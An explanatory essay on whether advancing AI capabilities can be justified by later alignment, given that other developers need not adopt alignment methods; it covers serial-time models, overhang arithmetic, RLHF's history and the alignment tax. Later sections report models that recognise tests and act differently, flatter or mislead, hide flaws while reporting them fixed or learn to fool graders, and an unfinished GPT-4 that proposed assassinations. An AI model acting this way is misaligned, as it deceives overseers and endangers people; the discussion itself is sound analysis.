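# Advancing AI Capabilities on the Promise of Later Alignment: The Objection from Other Developers

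## What is the objection, and what is it an objection to?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) keep making their systems more capable, although the methods for making those systems do what their makers intend are still imperfect. A common defence is the promise that researchers will have learned to control such systems by the time control really matters. The many-developers objection is that researchers may well keep this promise, but they would then have made only their own systems safe. Other companies and states would go on training and deploying different systems, with no obligation to use the same methods.

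*Capabilities research* is work that makes AI systems able to do more, whatever people then use them for. *Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its developer or user intends, though some writers use the word more broadly. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) quotes two early definitions of the broader kind. In 2014 the computer scientist Stuart Russell called for intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values", and shortly afterwards Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein applied the word to a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals. An AI that faithfully helps a swindler is aligned under the narrow definition but not under the broad one. The many-developers objection applies under either definition, because aligning one developer's system does not change the goals of another's.

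### The order in which technologies arrive

The defence draws on the principle of *differential technological development*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in *Existential risks* (2002), a survey of ways in which humanity might perish or permanently lose its potential. Bostrom argued that if a technology has large commercial potential, somebody will probably develop it, and no ban will be completely effective. An imperfect ban may be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach of a ban on tiny robots that copy themselves in the wild could destroy humanity. Societies can still influence how fast different technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. Bostrom therefore proposed that they try to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies.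 With nanotechnology, that means having defences in place before many independent powers can build the weapons, because a technology that many already share is extremely hard to contain. With biotechnology, it means speeding up vaccines and sensors and slowing down biological weapons.

Nielsen finds this too dismissive of bans, since locks on a house are worth having even though they will not stop a determined burglar. Bostrom later put the background assumption more strongly. According to the essay *Differential technological development*, his 2014 book *Superintelligence* framed a "technological completion conjecture": unless research and development effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. The conjecture does not specify when, so the order in which people obtain these capabilities can still matter even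 to someone who thinks they will eventually obtain them all. The preprint *Differential technology development* finds the principle of differential development useful even late in the spread of some harmful technologies, and names AI as one of the fields where it looks most promising.

The principle is hard to apply to AI because people disagree about whether AI is a technology to promote or to hold back. Bostrom's 2002 paper listed superintelligence, meaning an AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies to promote. Bostrom thought that humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence sooner or later anyway, and that a superintelligence could advise on policy and shorten the dangerous period before defences against nanotechnology were ready. Nielsen replies that this is far from obvious, because a superintelligence that helped attackers more than defenders would make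 the situation worse. Nielsen suspects that few people would now count work on superintelligence as an example of the principle, but also thinks it plausible that such a system will prove essential for developing protective technologies. Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield was similarly hard to classify. It looked purely defensive, yet many analysts warned that a country safe from retaliation would be readier to strike first.

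### The later-alignment justification

In its plain form the defence runs as follows.

*The later-alignment justification:* Advancing AI capabilities now is acceptable, because researchers will solve alignment before anyone needs the solution.

People reach this position for different reasons. Some researchers say their work advances capabilities but advances alignment more, so the world is better off overall. This applies the idea of differential technological development to a single research project. Others say that nobody can learn to align an advanced AI without having one to study. Nielsen reports that AI companies often make this second argument, saying they must build better systems and then align them to make progress on alignment. Nielsen thinks the companies are right about the ordinary alignment problem, which concerns the system they have now. The problem is that building better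 systems for this purpose also leads to much more capable systems that nobody has aligned.

In 2022 Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, argued against both routes in a short forum post, *A note about differential technological development*. Soares thinks that most research defended by the balance sheet does more harm than good, because some steps of alignment research must be done in sequence, and hastening advanced AI takes away years that extra researchers cannot replace. The note names several leading laboratories whose staff offer such justifications. When a reader asked why Anthropic was among them, Soares answered that laboratories were included based on how common it seemed there to believe that alignment research has to wait for an artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can match people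 across most intellectual work. Soares added that a laboratory with this belief does less damage if it has committed to not advancing the public frontier of capabilities.

Other readers questioned whether anyone can weigh how much a piece of work helps alignment against how much it advances capabilities. One held that only scaling, which means training larger models, really brings dangerous AI nearer, then added work that makes AI systems pursue goals. Another pointed to "scalable oversight", methods for supervising AI systems on tasks too hard for people to check unaided. Many of these methods, if they work well, also make the systems more capable, so it is unclear whether they should count as alignment, capabilities, or both. If well-informed people cannot agree on how to classify such work, a researcher's claim to have helped alignment more than capabilities does not carry much weight,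 particularly when researchers are judging their own work.

### The comment about the vaccine

Soares doubts that researchers will solve alignment in time. A commenter under the note argued that even if they can, the solution is not "a vaccine you can apply to all AI" that would make every system beneficial. The commenter wrote that companies, states and individuals elsewhere will surely keep training and deploying their own models, and asked why they would all apply somebody else's alignment principles or tools. The commenter concluded that there are serious problems with the premise that any amount of capabilities research is fine so long as "we" solve alignment.

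The two criticisms are independent, since someone can accept the commenter's while expecting a solution in time, or accept Soares's while thinking that a solution would immediately spread everywhere.

The comparison with a vaccine, if anything, overstates the protection that alignment offers. An effective vaccine gives the person who takes it some protection from neighbours who refuse it. Alignment in the narrow sense gives the adopter no such protection. It is more like good brakes, which make one car safer but do little for a pedestrian who steps out in front of another. Bostrom's examples of protective technologies, such as vaccines, sensors and protective gear, guard their owners against what somebody else has released. An aligned AI does that only if its owner uses it for defence and the defence succeeds.

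The commenter remarked that people don't have to believe in AGI to be bothered by this, which seems right. Suppose a company trains its chatbot to refuse to write fraudulent letters, and the training works perfectly. A swindler may still be able to get the letters from another company's chatbot. The company has ended its own product's part in fraud, which is worth doing, but there may be as much fraud in the world as before.

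Nielsen reached much the same point by a different path and called it the *stability problem*: a satisfactory solution for one AI system is not a solution for all AI systems, and in particular not for those that one's enemies build. Nielsen gives two reasons to take it seriously. A few years after an enormous team builds a frontier system, tiny teams with limited resources can often outperform it. Armed forces also have a considerable interest in AI, whose pioneering work the American defence research agency DARPA helped to fund, so it seems unlikely that every advanced system will respect human values. Nielsen concludes, more strongly than the commenter did, that if the stability problem is the main threat, society should rank it above alignment in the ordinary sense.

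### The objection in steps

Set out in full, the objection has four premises about AI, one premise about the justification, and two conclusions.

1. Some developer succeeds in aligning a powerful AI system.
2. Other developers, states among them, go on building systems of similar power.
3. They need not use the method that worked, and at least some of them do not use it.
4. An unaligned system can do grave harm that the aligned systems do not prevent.
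5. So aligning one system does not by itself make AI beneficial in general. (From 1 to 4.)
6. The later-alignment justification excuses capabilities work on the ground that alignment will make the results beneficial.
7. So solving alignment is not enough to justify the capabilities work. (From 5 and 6.)

Step 1 is a concession for the sake of argument. Steps 2, 3 and 4 are empirical claims. Step 6 is an interpretation of the justification, and a defender could reject it by justifying the work on other grounds, such as its value to medicine.

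Each of the empirical premises involves a question of degree. Step 2 depends on how far behind the other developers are. If they need six months to catch up, step 2 is practically true as soon as the first developer succeeds, but if they need twenty years, everyone else has that long to prepare. The first half of step 3, that a developer *need* not use a given method, is nearly trivial, but the argument depends on the second half, that some developers will not use it. The forum comment supports this only with a rhetorical question, which might have a good answer, since people usually want their tools to do what they intend.

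The argument depends most on step 4, as Bostrom's contrast between chemicals and nanobots helps to show. If unaligned AI is like ozone-destroying chemicals, partial adoption of a good method brings most of the benefit, and the world can manage the exceptions. But one exception is enough to cause a catastrophe if unaligned AI is like a self-copying robot. The forum comment does not endorse either comparison. However, the fewer exceptions one expects at step 3, the more damage each must do for the argument to succeed.

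Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone grants step 1 and gives each of steps 2, 3 and 4 a probability of 0.8 if the steps before it hold. The probability that all three hold is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. So a person can find every premise quite likely and still be nearly evenly split on whether this route leads to step 5. The forum comment's tone suggests more confidence than that. But the later-alignment justification needs alignment to be *enough*, and an even chance that it is not enough would be a poor basis for a project that could do grave harm.

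Step 7 removes one defence of capabilities work, but it does not show that the work is wrong. To show that the work does harm, a critic must add that it increases the danger from *other* developers, for instance because they copy published results or speed up to compete. If the others would have reached the same point at the same time anyway, the objection still shows that alignment does not guarantee a good outcome, but it gives no reason to think that this developer made the outcome worse.

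### Necessary and sufficient

The objection is that solving alignment is not sufficient for a good outcome, but this does not make alignment research useless. If somebody builds very powerful AI and nobody knows how to align it, it hardly matters whether a responsible company or a reckless one gets there first, because neither can make its system do what the company wants. A good outcome therefore requires some solution if anyone builds such systems. Nielsen, who presses the stability problem hard, still counts successful alignment work as an example of differential technological development, and Soares regards progress on alignment as humanity's biggest hope.

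The distinction matters because the two kinds of work need different defences. A researcher who studies only alignment can say that the world needs the result, even if it needs other things too. Someone who advances capabilities on the promise of later alignment also has to justify adding now to a danger that they say alignment will remove.

### What "solved" can mean

The later-alignment justification gets much of its persuasive force from the word "solved", which can mean at least three things. When a reader of another forum post, *AGI deployment as an act of aggression*, proposed setting alignment aside for the sake of discussion, a commenter pointed out that this assumes both that a solution exists and that it is easy enough, or coordination good enough, for every new AGI to be aligned as well.

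A developer may have one aligned system, meaning a powerful AI that does what the developer intends. The method used to align it may be secret, expensive, or tied to that system's design. Aligning this one system does not affect steps 2, 3 or 4 of the objection.

If the method is published, anyone who builds such a system can find out how to align it. They may still fail to do so because of cost, haste, indifference or malice. Publication therefore makes step 3 less likely, but doesn't refute it.

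If a method is in universal use, everyone who builds a system powerful enough to do grave harm applies it correctly to each new system. Step 3 is then false, and the objection, as set out above, fails.

Researchers can produce an aligned system and publish a method, but universal use depends on every developer in the world, including those the researchers will never meet. The later-alignment justification looks strongest when it uses "solved" to cover both one aligned system, which is what its evidence concerns, and universal use, which its promised benefit requires. A developer who says that alignment will be "solved" in time should say whether this means one aligned system, a published method, or universal use.

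Even universal use of an alignment solution might not prevent disaster. A 2024 forum post, *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, assumes that alignment succeeds and that the resulting AIs follow their owners' orders. It predicts that such AIs will spread to more and more owners, any of whom could order an AI to hide, improve itself and strike first. The post compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played only once, by a growing number of parties. Each party does better by attacking, whatever the others do, although all of them would be better off if none attacked. This objection is wider than the one about the vaccine because it drops step 3, and disaster could result from what people do with obedient machines, even if no system is unaligned.

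### The replies in the thread

The discussion under Soares's note contains three replies to the objection, each aimed at a different empirical premise. The commenter had already heard two of them and called both "fairy tales", without explaining why.

Some people object to step 2 on the grounds that the first aligned AGI would eliminate all the others. Some object to step 3 by saying that good people outnumber bad ones, so everyone will naturally adopt alignment techniques once they are available. Another participant answered step 4 by arguing that aligned AIs could copy whatever strategies unaligned ones use to gain power, and so compete successfully. On that view, the world could live with some unaligned AIs, much as a country can live with some dishonest companies as long as its government and police are reasonably honest.

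## Does capabilities work bring alignment closer faster than it brings danger?

Defenders of the later-alignment justification accept that capabilities work shortens the time left before dangerous AI arrives, but argue that it makes the remaining time far more productive for alignment research. People who have estimated both effects disagree by factors of ten or more, mostly because they disagree about how much of alignment research can be sped up.

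### The case for pressing on

Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on training AI systems with human ratings, defended that work in a 2023 essay. He argued that researchers can make little progress on the harder alignment problems until they have tried the basic solutions, and that they need real systems to test their theories of how AI will fail. For example, researchers who suspect that an AI will learn to mislead its human raters can study this much better with an AI capable of doing so. Most engineering fields advance by building something, watching it fail and fixing it, and defenders of capabilities work ask why AI safety should be different.

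Holding back can also create an *overhang*, capability that existing hardware or models already allow but nobody has yet brought out. If cautious researchers decline to make an obvious improvement, the public keeps underestimating AI until somebody else makes the improvement and abilities jump. Christiano applied the same reasoning to spending. He would rather the first world-changing AI cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because a company already spending heavily has less room to speed up suddenly.

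Safety effort will probably also grow as the danger becomes visible. More good researchers will want to work on an existing unaligned AI than on a predicted one, and companies will have stronger commercial reasons to pay them. Christiano guessed that most safety work in 2023 was worth less than a tenth as much as work done close to a catastrophe.

Finally, AI systems may do much of the research themselves. In *rohinmshah's Shortform*, Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, describes the company's paper on its approach to safety. One of the paper's background assumptions is that if AI greatly speeds up capabilities research, it could speed up safety research to match.

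Together, these points make a respectable case. If nearly all the useful alignment work will happen in the last few years, with much better tools and many more people, then giving up a year of work at today's level would set alignment back only a little.

### Soares's model of serial time

Soares's note answers with a deliberately simple model. Suppose aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be divided into five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. (Soares thinks it more realistic that 1,800 people would take ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time, which also comes to 900 useful person-years.) The other 100 person-years fall into four blocks, each of which takes 25 years however many people work on it. The blocks can run in parallel, but the project still takes at least 25 years. The main constraint is *serial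 time*, meaning calendar time for steps that must follow one another.

If AGI is 26 years away, the project has one year to spare. Capabilities work that brings AGI two years closer leaves only 24 years, so the project fails even if that work immediately completes all 900 of the shareable person-years.

Soares thinks some research could take 25 years however many people work on it. In his view, many people can study the behaviour of existing systems at once, but finding the right concepts for thinking about minds is slower. Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry each seem to have needed one person thinking for years. Sometimes a field also has to train a new generation on half-right ideas before anyone can improve on them. If alignment needs three such rounds, many talented people arriving five years before the end will not be enough. Soares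 is more tolerant of theoretical research that might accidentally advance capabilities, because it also advances this slower part of alignment.

A conscientious capabilities researcher might promise to stop just short of danger and use the remaining time for alignment. Soares expects little time to remain by then, because other groups will be making the same discoveries, researchers will have published most of the key ideas, laboratories are bad at keeping secrets from hackers, and excited people will convince themselves that it is safe to go on. So part of the many-developers objection applies even before anyone has solved alignment, because the time a developer gains by pausing depends on what other developers do.

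The result is very different if the serial part is small. Suppose that researchers can share out all 1,000 person-years in five-year pieces. With AGI 26 years away, success then depends mainly on the total amount of work. Thirty good researchers working for 26 years supply 780 person-years, which is too few. Now suppose that more capable models bring AGI two years closer but also attract thirty more researchers for the last twelve years. The field then supplies 30 × 12 + 60 × 12 = 1,080 person-years and succeeds, although the same capabilities work would have made it fail in Soares's version.

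The model is also persuasive partly because it assumes a known date for AGI. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 10 and 40 years from now. A project that needs 25 serial years then has a 50% chance of having enough time, and moving every possible date two years closer cuts this to about 43%. That loss is serious, but it might be worth accepting if the same capabilities work raised the chance of finishing the shareable part from 50% to 80%, because the overall chance of success would rise from 25% to about 35%. Soares would reject those figures, since he argues in the note that the shareable work is not the bottleneck. His argument therefore requires both that the serial part is long and that the shareable part will probably get done anyway.

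The evidence for either claim is thin. A forum commenter on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* complained that Soares gives no real evidence or argument that alignment is serial and capabilities research is not. This is a little harsh, because Soares's note does offer examples from the history of science. But those are famous cases of slow conceptual work, and we cannot tell from them whether alignment is similar.

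Serial time may also shrink if machines do the thinking. Nielsen (2025) says in *ASI existential risk* that whoever can build one artificial mind beyond the human level can run a million of them, each a thousand times faster. At that speed, Soares's 25 years of human thought would take about nine days, although experiments would still take as long as the hardware needs, and somebody would have to trust the machine's conclusions.

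### How much time does the work cost?

The discussion in which that complaint appeared is the most useful attempt to quantify the trade-off. It began with *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a post by Conjecture, an AI company concerned with safety. Conjecture argued that anyone who thinks unaligned AGI has more than a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe should regard speeding up public progress towards it as obviously bad. It allowed that there might be exceptions, but only with an overwhelming case. Investors, journals and the press all reward capabilities work, so people will find plausible arguments for it whether or not it is wise, and any group can act on such an argument without asking the others.

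Conjecture also warned that small steps compound, and illustrated this with an exponential curve on which a small early increase in capabilities brings a lethal AGI much sooner. Shah objected that the "small" increase on the graph was equal to an advance of between a third and a half of the time left before the catastrophe. Shah is right if capabilities grow in proportion to their present level, that is, as e^(kt). Multiplying them by a factor m then brings every later level forward by ln(m)/k, whether the boost comes early or late. If capabilities double every year, for example, a 1% boost brings all later dates forward by about five days, including those a decade away. Conjecture replied that the graph was only a reminder that effects compound. The time lost might still increase if capabilities grow faster than exponentially, but nobody in the discussion modeled this.

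Christiano, whose essay Conjecture had quoted, answered that some of the lost time comes back. It is plausible, Christiano wrote, that making AI look one year better today brings dangerous AI only half a year closer. Better models attract money, but new chips, trained staff and working products all take time of their own. On these figures the world loses one year now and regains half a year later. If a later year is worth twice as much for safety as a present one, the trade breaks even:

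−1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0

More generally, let r be the share of the lost time that is later regained, and w the value of a later year relative to a present one. The trade is worthwhile only if r × w is greater than 1.

Both numbers are hard to estimate. A contributor from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, reported preliminary work relevant to r. The group looked at past advances in AI and other technologies, and a large advance seemed to have no effect on the proportional rate of progress afterwards. The data were limited and the group had done no rigorous statistics. But if the pattern holds for AI, r is close to zero, and later years would have to be enormously more valuable for the trade to be worthwhile.

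Another commenter described two extreme cases. In the first, an overhang is the only remaining barrier to AGI, and closing it quickly is plainly bad. In the second, AGI is certain to arrive in exactly X years, and pressing a button would produce half of the remaining research at once, followed by a complete halt for X/2 years. Pressing the button would be good, because researchers would get better systems to study and lose no time. Real capabilities work never comes with a guaranteed halt, so it always lies somewhere between the two cases.

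Even without data, we can say that w must fall as the end approaches, since the present is then already one of the valuable later years. Once w has fallen to 1, the trade loses for any r below 1. Christiano seems to have held roughly this view, thinking that faster progress was probably good for the world until about GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, and probably bad after that. Christiano added that this might look wrong in hindsight if the safety work of 2023 turned out to matter very little compared with what came later. Conjecture agreed that there was a turning point but placed it at GPT-2, a year earlier.

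In 2023, the person who had worked out the best version of the overhang argument already doubted that it still favoured faster progress. AI systems are far more capable now. A developer who relies on the argument today should explain what alignment researchers will have in later years that they lack now.

### The side effects of safety work

Most alignment researchers do not try to advance capabilities, though their work may do so by accident. A commenter in the Conjecture discussion estimated the harm from such accidents using three factors.

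A is the share of AI researchers who work on safety, between 1% and 10% depending on who is counted. B is how much those researchers accidentally speed up capabilities, as a fraction of how much they would if they worked on capabilities directly. C is the harm of bringing capabilities forward by a month divided by the benefit of bringing safety research forward by a month. The commenter guessed 10% for B and 10 for C.

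For each month of safety progress, safety researchers therefore also produce A × B months of capabilities progress, each of which does C times as much harm as a month of safety progress does good. With A at 1%, the harm is 0.01 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.01, or 1% of the value of the safety work. With A at 10%, it is 10%. The commenter thought the true figure was nearer 1%, because better hardware and other influences account for most of what brings AGI closer. Avoiding every risky topic would lose much more value. If researchers gave up 30% of possible safety topics, they would lose more than 30% of the value, because people would crowd into the remaining topics.

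The commenter named B as the main point of disagreement. Many people in the field seem to think that B is about 100%, and for good alignment work perhaps 1,000%, which would mean that such work advances capabilities ten times as much as working on them directly. With A and C unchanged, the results are:

| B | Cost if A is 1% | Cost if A is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% of the value of safety work | 10% |
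| 100% | 10% | 100% |
| 1,000% | 100% | 1,000% |

Nobody in the discussion had measured B, and the results in the table depend heavily on it. The side effects are minor at the commenter's own value of B, but at the highest value they cancel out or greatly outweigh the benefits of safety work.

Even the low estimate does not help the later-alignment justification much, because it concerns people who aim at safety and advance capabilities by accident. For a company that trains larger models on purpose, B is 100% by definition and the safety benefit is whatever the company can show, so it should not use the 1% figure to defend its main business. Another commenter made the same distinction and thought that deliberately advancing AI to make it safer mattered far more than advancing it by accident. Conjecture agreed and said its post was mainly about deliberate acceleration.

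### The test case: training on human ratings

Alignment research has clearly affected capabilities in one large case, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rate an AI's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developer trains the AI to give answers for which the second model predicts high ratings.

Christiano first wrote about the approach in 2015 and began working on it at OpenAI in 2017. Christiano hoped to build up to scalable oversight, in which AI systems help the human judges. All such methods learn from expensive human judgements, which most researchers at the time thought impractical, so somebody had to show that the simple version worked. *What just happened?*, a retrospective on the alignment field, treats Christiano's writings as the main arguments that moved the field towards practical experiments. The OpenAI team completed its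 first language-model project in 2019, and some of its members later applied the method to the company's products, with ChatGPT following in November 2022.

In 2023, Christiano still defended the work on RLHF. He argued that it had dealt with the ordinary faults of language models, which let researchers move on to deeper ones, and that it had made it easier to produce realistic examples of those deeper faults, such as a model that learns to mislead its raters. As for the harm, his wild guess was that this work and other early language-model training had brought powerful AI closer by a few days. He thought other people would soon have developed RLHF, or something just as good, anyway.

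A critic who replied to the essay thought the harm was much greater. The critic argued that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, which added about $10 billion of investment in AI, and that at least half of this was due to RLHF. Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was free and easy to use, and because the public had not noticed how good language models already were. The critic put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano estimated that this increase might bring AGI one or two weeks closer, and that the ChatGPT release as a whole had brought it one to four weeks closer. The critic's estimate was 8 to 16 weeks, because the new money was aimed more directly at AGI.

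Christiano and the critic also disagreed about the chatbot that Microsoft released in its Bing search engine in early 2023, which insulted and threatened some users. The critic believed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and took its behaviour as evidence that companies need RLHF to make a chatbot they can sell. Christiano thought that Microsoft had trained it badly, since other models without RLHF did not have the same faults. Neither knew for certain how Microsoft had trained it, so the case is weak evidence for either view.

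Nielsen expects what happened with ChatGPT to happen again. RLHF made ChatGPT polite enough for users, governments and the press to welcome it, which helped start a furious race. Better alignment methods will make later systems acceptable in the same way, and so bring more dangerous ones sooner. Nielsen compares alignment researchers to a swimmer who hopes to reach the Olympics and works on strengthening weak arms. Stronger arms help up to a point, but a swimmer who trains only for arm strength will end up with a weightlifter's body and swim more slowly. Alignment is likewise only part of making AI safe, and Nielsen thinks much alignment work has damaged that larger aim.

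Christiano seems to have the stronger argument about time. Even the critic's higher figure is less than four months, and it isn't absurd to give up a few months for a method on which so much later research depends. But apart from time, the critic worried most about the number of developers. Before ChatGPT, a few fairly independent laboratories led the field. Afterwards, two of the largest companies in the world were racing each other as well, and the critic thought they were less careful. Another participant suggested that such large companies might welcome regulation that hampers smaller rivals, but this was a guess. If the critic is right, the most successful alignment method of its time gave other developers a reason to hurry.

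That suggests funders should be selective about which alignment research they support, not that such research is a mistake. In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) note that alignment work has both commercial and safety value. They advise governments, and others who aim to act in the public interest, to support specifically the alignment work that reduces the risk of accidents or misuse.

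### Can AI do the alignment research?

Alignment research done largely by AI systems is now the most important part of the case for continuing capabilities work. If it works, it answers Soares's objection about serial time and provides the extra researchers at the end. But AI can also automate capabilities research, possibly sooner, because developers can check that work against fairly objective measures such as test scores and revenue, and can try again after a failure. In alignment research, people have to judge whether a result is right, and they may not get a second chance. Others reply that AI systems will be able to do tasks lasting hours well before tasks lasting months, and that short tasks make up more of alignment research than of capabilities research.

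Some researchers therefore want to speed up only the abilities needed for alignment. Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny argue that an AI fit to take over safety research must be broadly aligned, good at AI research, and good at messy conceptual questions. They suggest developing the necessary skills ahead of general ability, because handing over the work is safer while AI systems are less capable. Wei Dai proposes making AI systems better strategists, partly in the hope that they would help arrange a pause.

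Proposals of this kind led to a dispute on the forum LessWrong in 2026. The critic who started it doubted that anyone can separate skill at alignment research from skill at capabilities research, because present systems are bad at both for the same reason: they reason poorly where nobody can check the answer. The instruction to "think step by step" seemed a harmless way to get better answers from a model, but it helped inspire later reasoning models. The critic also argued that faster progress hurts projects that mainly need time, such as campaigning for a pause or developing ways to verify how others use their computing power. Above all, the critic thought that trust is scarcer than skill, and that nobody should hand alignment research to an AI that flatters or misleads its users, however good it is at philosophy.

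The main defender answered that skills are more separable than this. Suppose one of the last speakers of Ainu, a language of northern Japan, taught an AI to hold ethical debates in Ainu. The AI would become much better at debating in Ainu but hardly any better at debating in general. Training an AI in moral philosophy might likewise do little to help it design new AI systems. Companies already spend so much on automating their own research that a few outsiders would add almost nothing. The defender was more worried about abilities that no company is trying to develop, such as finding flaws in the measures that keep an AI under control. As for trust, the defender thought current models were aligned enough that making them more skilled also makes them more useful for alignment research, citing the progress between two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus.

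The critic conceded that narrow skills such as philosophy probably help alignment more than they help capabilities, and did not claim to know that the strategy does harm overall. Their remaining disagreement is largely factual, about how far training on one kind of reasoning improves other kinds. The defender's point about company spending is persuasive, but it justifies only small projects by outsiders. It doesn't justify the companies' own work, because their spending is the reason outsiders make so little difference.

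Neither side could offer much evidence about automated research. The defender cited Claude Opus's progress in empirical alignment work, meaning experiments on real models, but this doesn't show whether AI can do the conceptual work that Soares thinks is slow. The defender's own experience with conceptual work was less encouraging. While building a dataset on decision theory, the study of rational choice, the defender sometimes saw two older Claude models produce arguments that an action was better because 0 is greater than 1. The defender did not remember them making such blunders in other mathematical work. This fits the view that skills are separable, but it also means that a model can be good at mathematics and still unreliable on the questions that alignment researchers most need answered.

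As the defender explained, original ideas are also easier to train for in some fields than in others. If a program can check the answers, a developer can let a model attempt problems a billion times and reward the rare attempt that contains a clever new idea. Without a reliable check, the developer will probably never find that attempt among the confused ones, and may instead teach the model to fool whoever grades it.

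In alignment research, an AI that mistakenly reports a dangerous flaw as fixed, when it has only hidden the flaw, could leave its developer worse off than if the AI had done nothing. So an increase in automated research is weaker evidence of progress in alignment than in capabilities.

### How well aligned are leading systems now?

In everyday use, the leading systems mostly do what their users ask, which is an achievement and a large part of why people pay for them. But for the later-alignment justification to hold, systems must also keep doing what their developers intend when the stakes are high and nobody is checking, and developers must be able to tell whether their systems will.

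The defender in the LessWrong dispute judged present models aligned enough to help with research, but that is a lower standard. The critic pointed out that current systems can be dishonest or flattering, and can depart from the character and written principles that their developers train them to follow. Researchers cannot yet reliably prevent even these visible faults. The critic expects more such faults as training methods become more extreme, and possibly hidden ones once models are capable enough.

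Good behaviour is also hard to interpret. Training on human ratings removes behaviour that looks bad to the raters, but it can leave bad behaviour that looks fine to them. The critic also listed models' ability to recognise when they are being tested as an unsolved problem. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. This does not show that any model has bad intentions, but it means that good test results alone cannot show that a leading system is aligned in the sense the justification requires.

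This difficulty also weakens the argument that capabilities work gives researchers better models to study. Researchers in 2026 have much better models than Christiano had in 2017 and have learned a great deal from them, but a model is harder to study if it can recognise a test. The gain from waiting for more capable systems (w in the overhang arithmetic) could shrink if each generation of models is harder to examine than the last.

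### What a favourable trade would buy

Suppose the defenders are right that the serial part of alignment is short, that most of the lost time is recovered, and that AI systems will be honest and capable researchers. Capabilities work then makes it more likely that somebody will align a powerful system. The many-developers objection already grants that somebody will do so, in step 1. Steps 2, 3 and 4 concern what other developers build, which methods they use and what harm their systems can do. Capabilities work can only make these worse, since it can bring in more developers and make them hurry, as RLHF may have done.

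The losses and benefits also fall on different people. When capabilities work brings dangerous AI a year closer, everyone loses that year, including governments that are preparing laws and engineers who are building defences. The alignment research it makes possible helps only where developers use it. Suppose r × w is 1.2, so the trade looks worthwhile, but developers apply the resulting methods to only three-quarters of the dangerous systems. If the benefit shrinks in proportion, it falls to 1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9, and the trade is no longer worthwhile. Even this assumption is generous, because if a single unaligned system can cause a catastrophe, applying the methods to three-quarters of the dangerous systems may be worth very little.

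## Would other developers use an alignment method that works?

Self-interest is the most promising reason to expect other developers to adopt an alignment method that works. Whether it is enough depends on what the method costs and whether developers can adopt only the profitable part.

### The alignment tax

The *alignment tax* is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of an aligned system compared with an unaligned one. The forum writers markovial and Dakara describe two extremes. With no tax, an aligned AI performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. At the maximum tax, alignment destroys all performance, and people must choose between an unaligned AI and none. They expect the actual tax to fall between these extremes.

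*Current work in AI alignment* (Christiano, 2020) discusses several ways of lowering the tax. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the *alignment tax*, Christiano distinguishes this approach from getting developers to accept the tax, either by persuading them individually or by helping groups of them accept it together. Lowering the tax has a large advantage where there are many developers, because a published method that lowers it does so for everybody, while persuasion has to reach every developer, including the hostile ones.

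A commenter on Soares's note made an optimistic case. If alignment research makes an aligned AI as easy and cheap to build as an unaligned one, and the aligned AI is even slightly better for its owner, then people have a reason to choose it without a treaty or a change of heart. The commenter cited InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human ratings, as a sign that alignment can have commercial value, but warned that this may not be true of all alignment work.

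The reply works even if the alignment tax is above zero, because a self-interested developer will build an aligned system whenever alignment adds more to revenue than to costs. RLHF seems to have met this condition easily, because it turned language models into products that people wanted.

However, v includes only what the developer gains. An AI that reliably follows its owner's instructions is worth money to the owner. An AI that also protects strangers may be worth no more to the owner, and sometimes less, because it will refuse some requests the owner would have paid for. So the same research programme can produce one method that other developers adopt without encouragement and another that hardly any of them adopt.

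The size of c for a given method also depends on how far behind the nearest competitor is. A developer that spends three extra months on testing gives up little if that competitor is two years behind, but may lose its lead if the competitor is two months behind.

### Copying the first success

In 2020 the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger argued that later developers would mostly copy whatever worked first. Training the first advanced AI will cost far more than running it, so its developer can run many copies, and most organisations will find it cheaper to buy or license one than to train a rival. A few will insist on training their own, such as a state that doesn't trust another state's AI, but a failed training run is so expensive that the cautious choice is to repeat what worked. The first AI will probably also help to build its successors, so they are likely to be aligned in the same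 way. Reckless developers will eventually be able to afford an equivalent system, but Hubinger expected the leaders to be so far ahead by then that these latecomers would pose little threat.

Hubinger concluded that nearly all advanced AI systems will probably be aligned to about the same degree, or nearly all will be misaligned. If he is right, step 3 of the many-developers objection is false, and whether later systems are aligned depends almost entirely on the first one.

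A reader asked whether a competitor would skimp on alignment that the first developer had spent money on but that its system didn't need for everyday tasks. Hubinger answered that everyone building an AI will want it aligned, and that copying the earlier method is the easiest and least risky way to achieve this. This answer is convincing if alignment is built into the rest of training, so that removing it takes more effort than keeping it, but much less convincing if alignment is a separate stage that a developer can shorten or skip.

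OpenAI's GPT-4 is some evidence that at least some alignment work is separate from the work that makes a model useful. Guest and colleagues describe how OpenAI first used human ratings to make the model as helpful as possible, and only then used the same technique to make it harmless. A tester who tried the version between the two stages found that it tried to satisfy any request, however vicious. When the tester pretended to be a radical who wanted to slow AI down, the model proposed assassinating leading figures in the field and named them. Nobody suggests that OpenAI meant to release this version, but it was already a capable and obedient assistant, and a competitor copying OpenAI's technique could have stopped there and saved the cost of the second stage.

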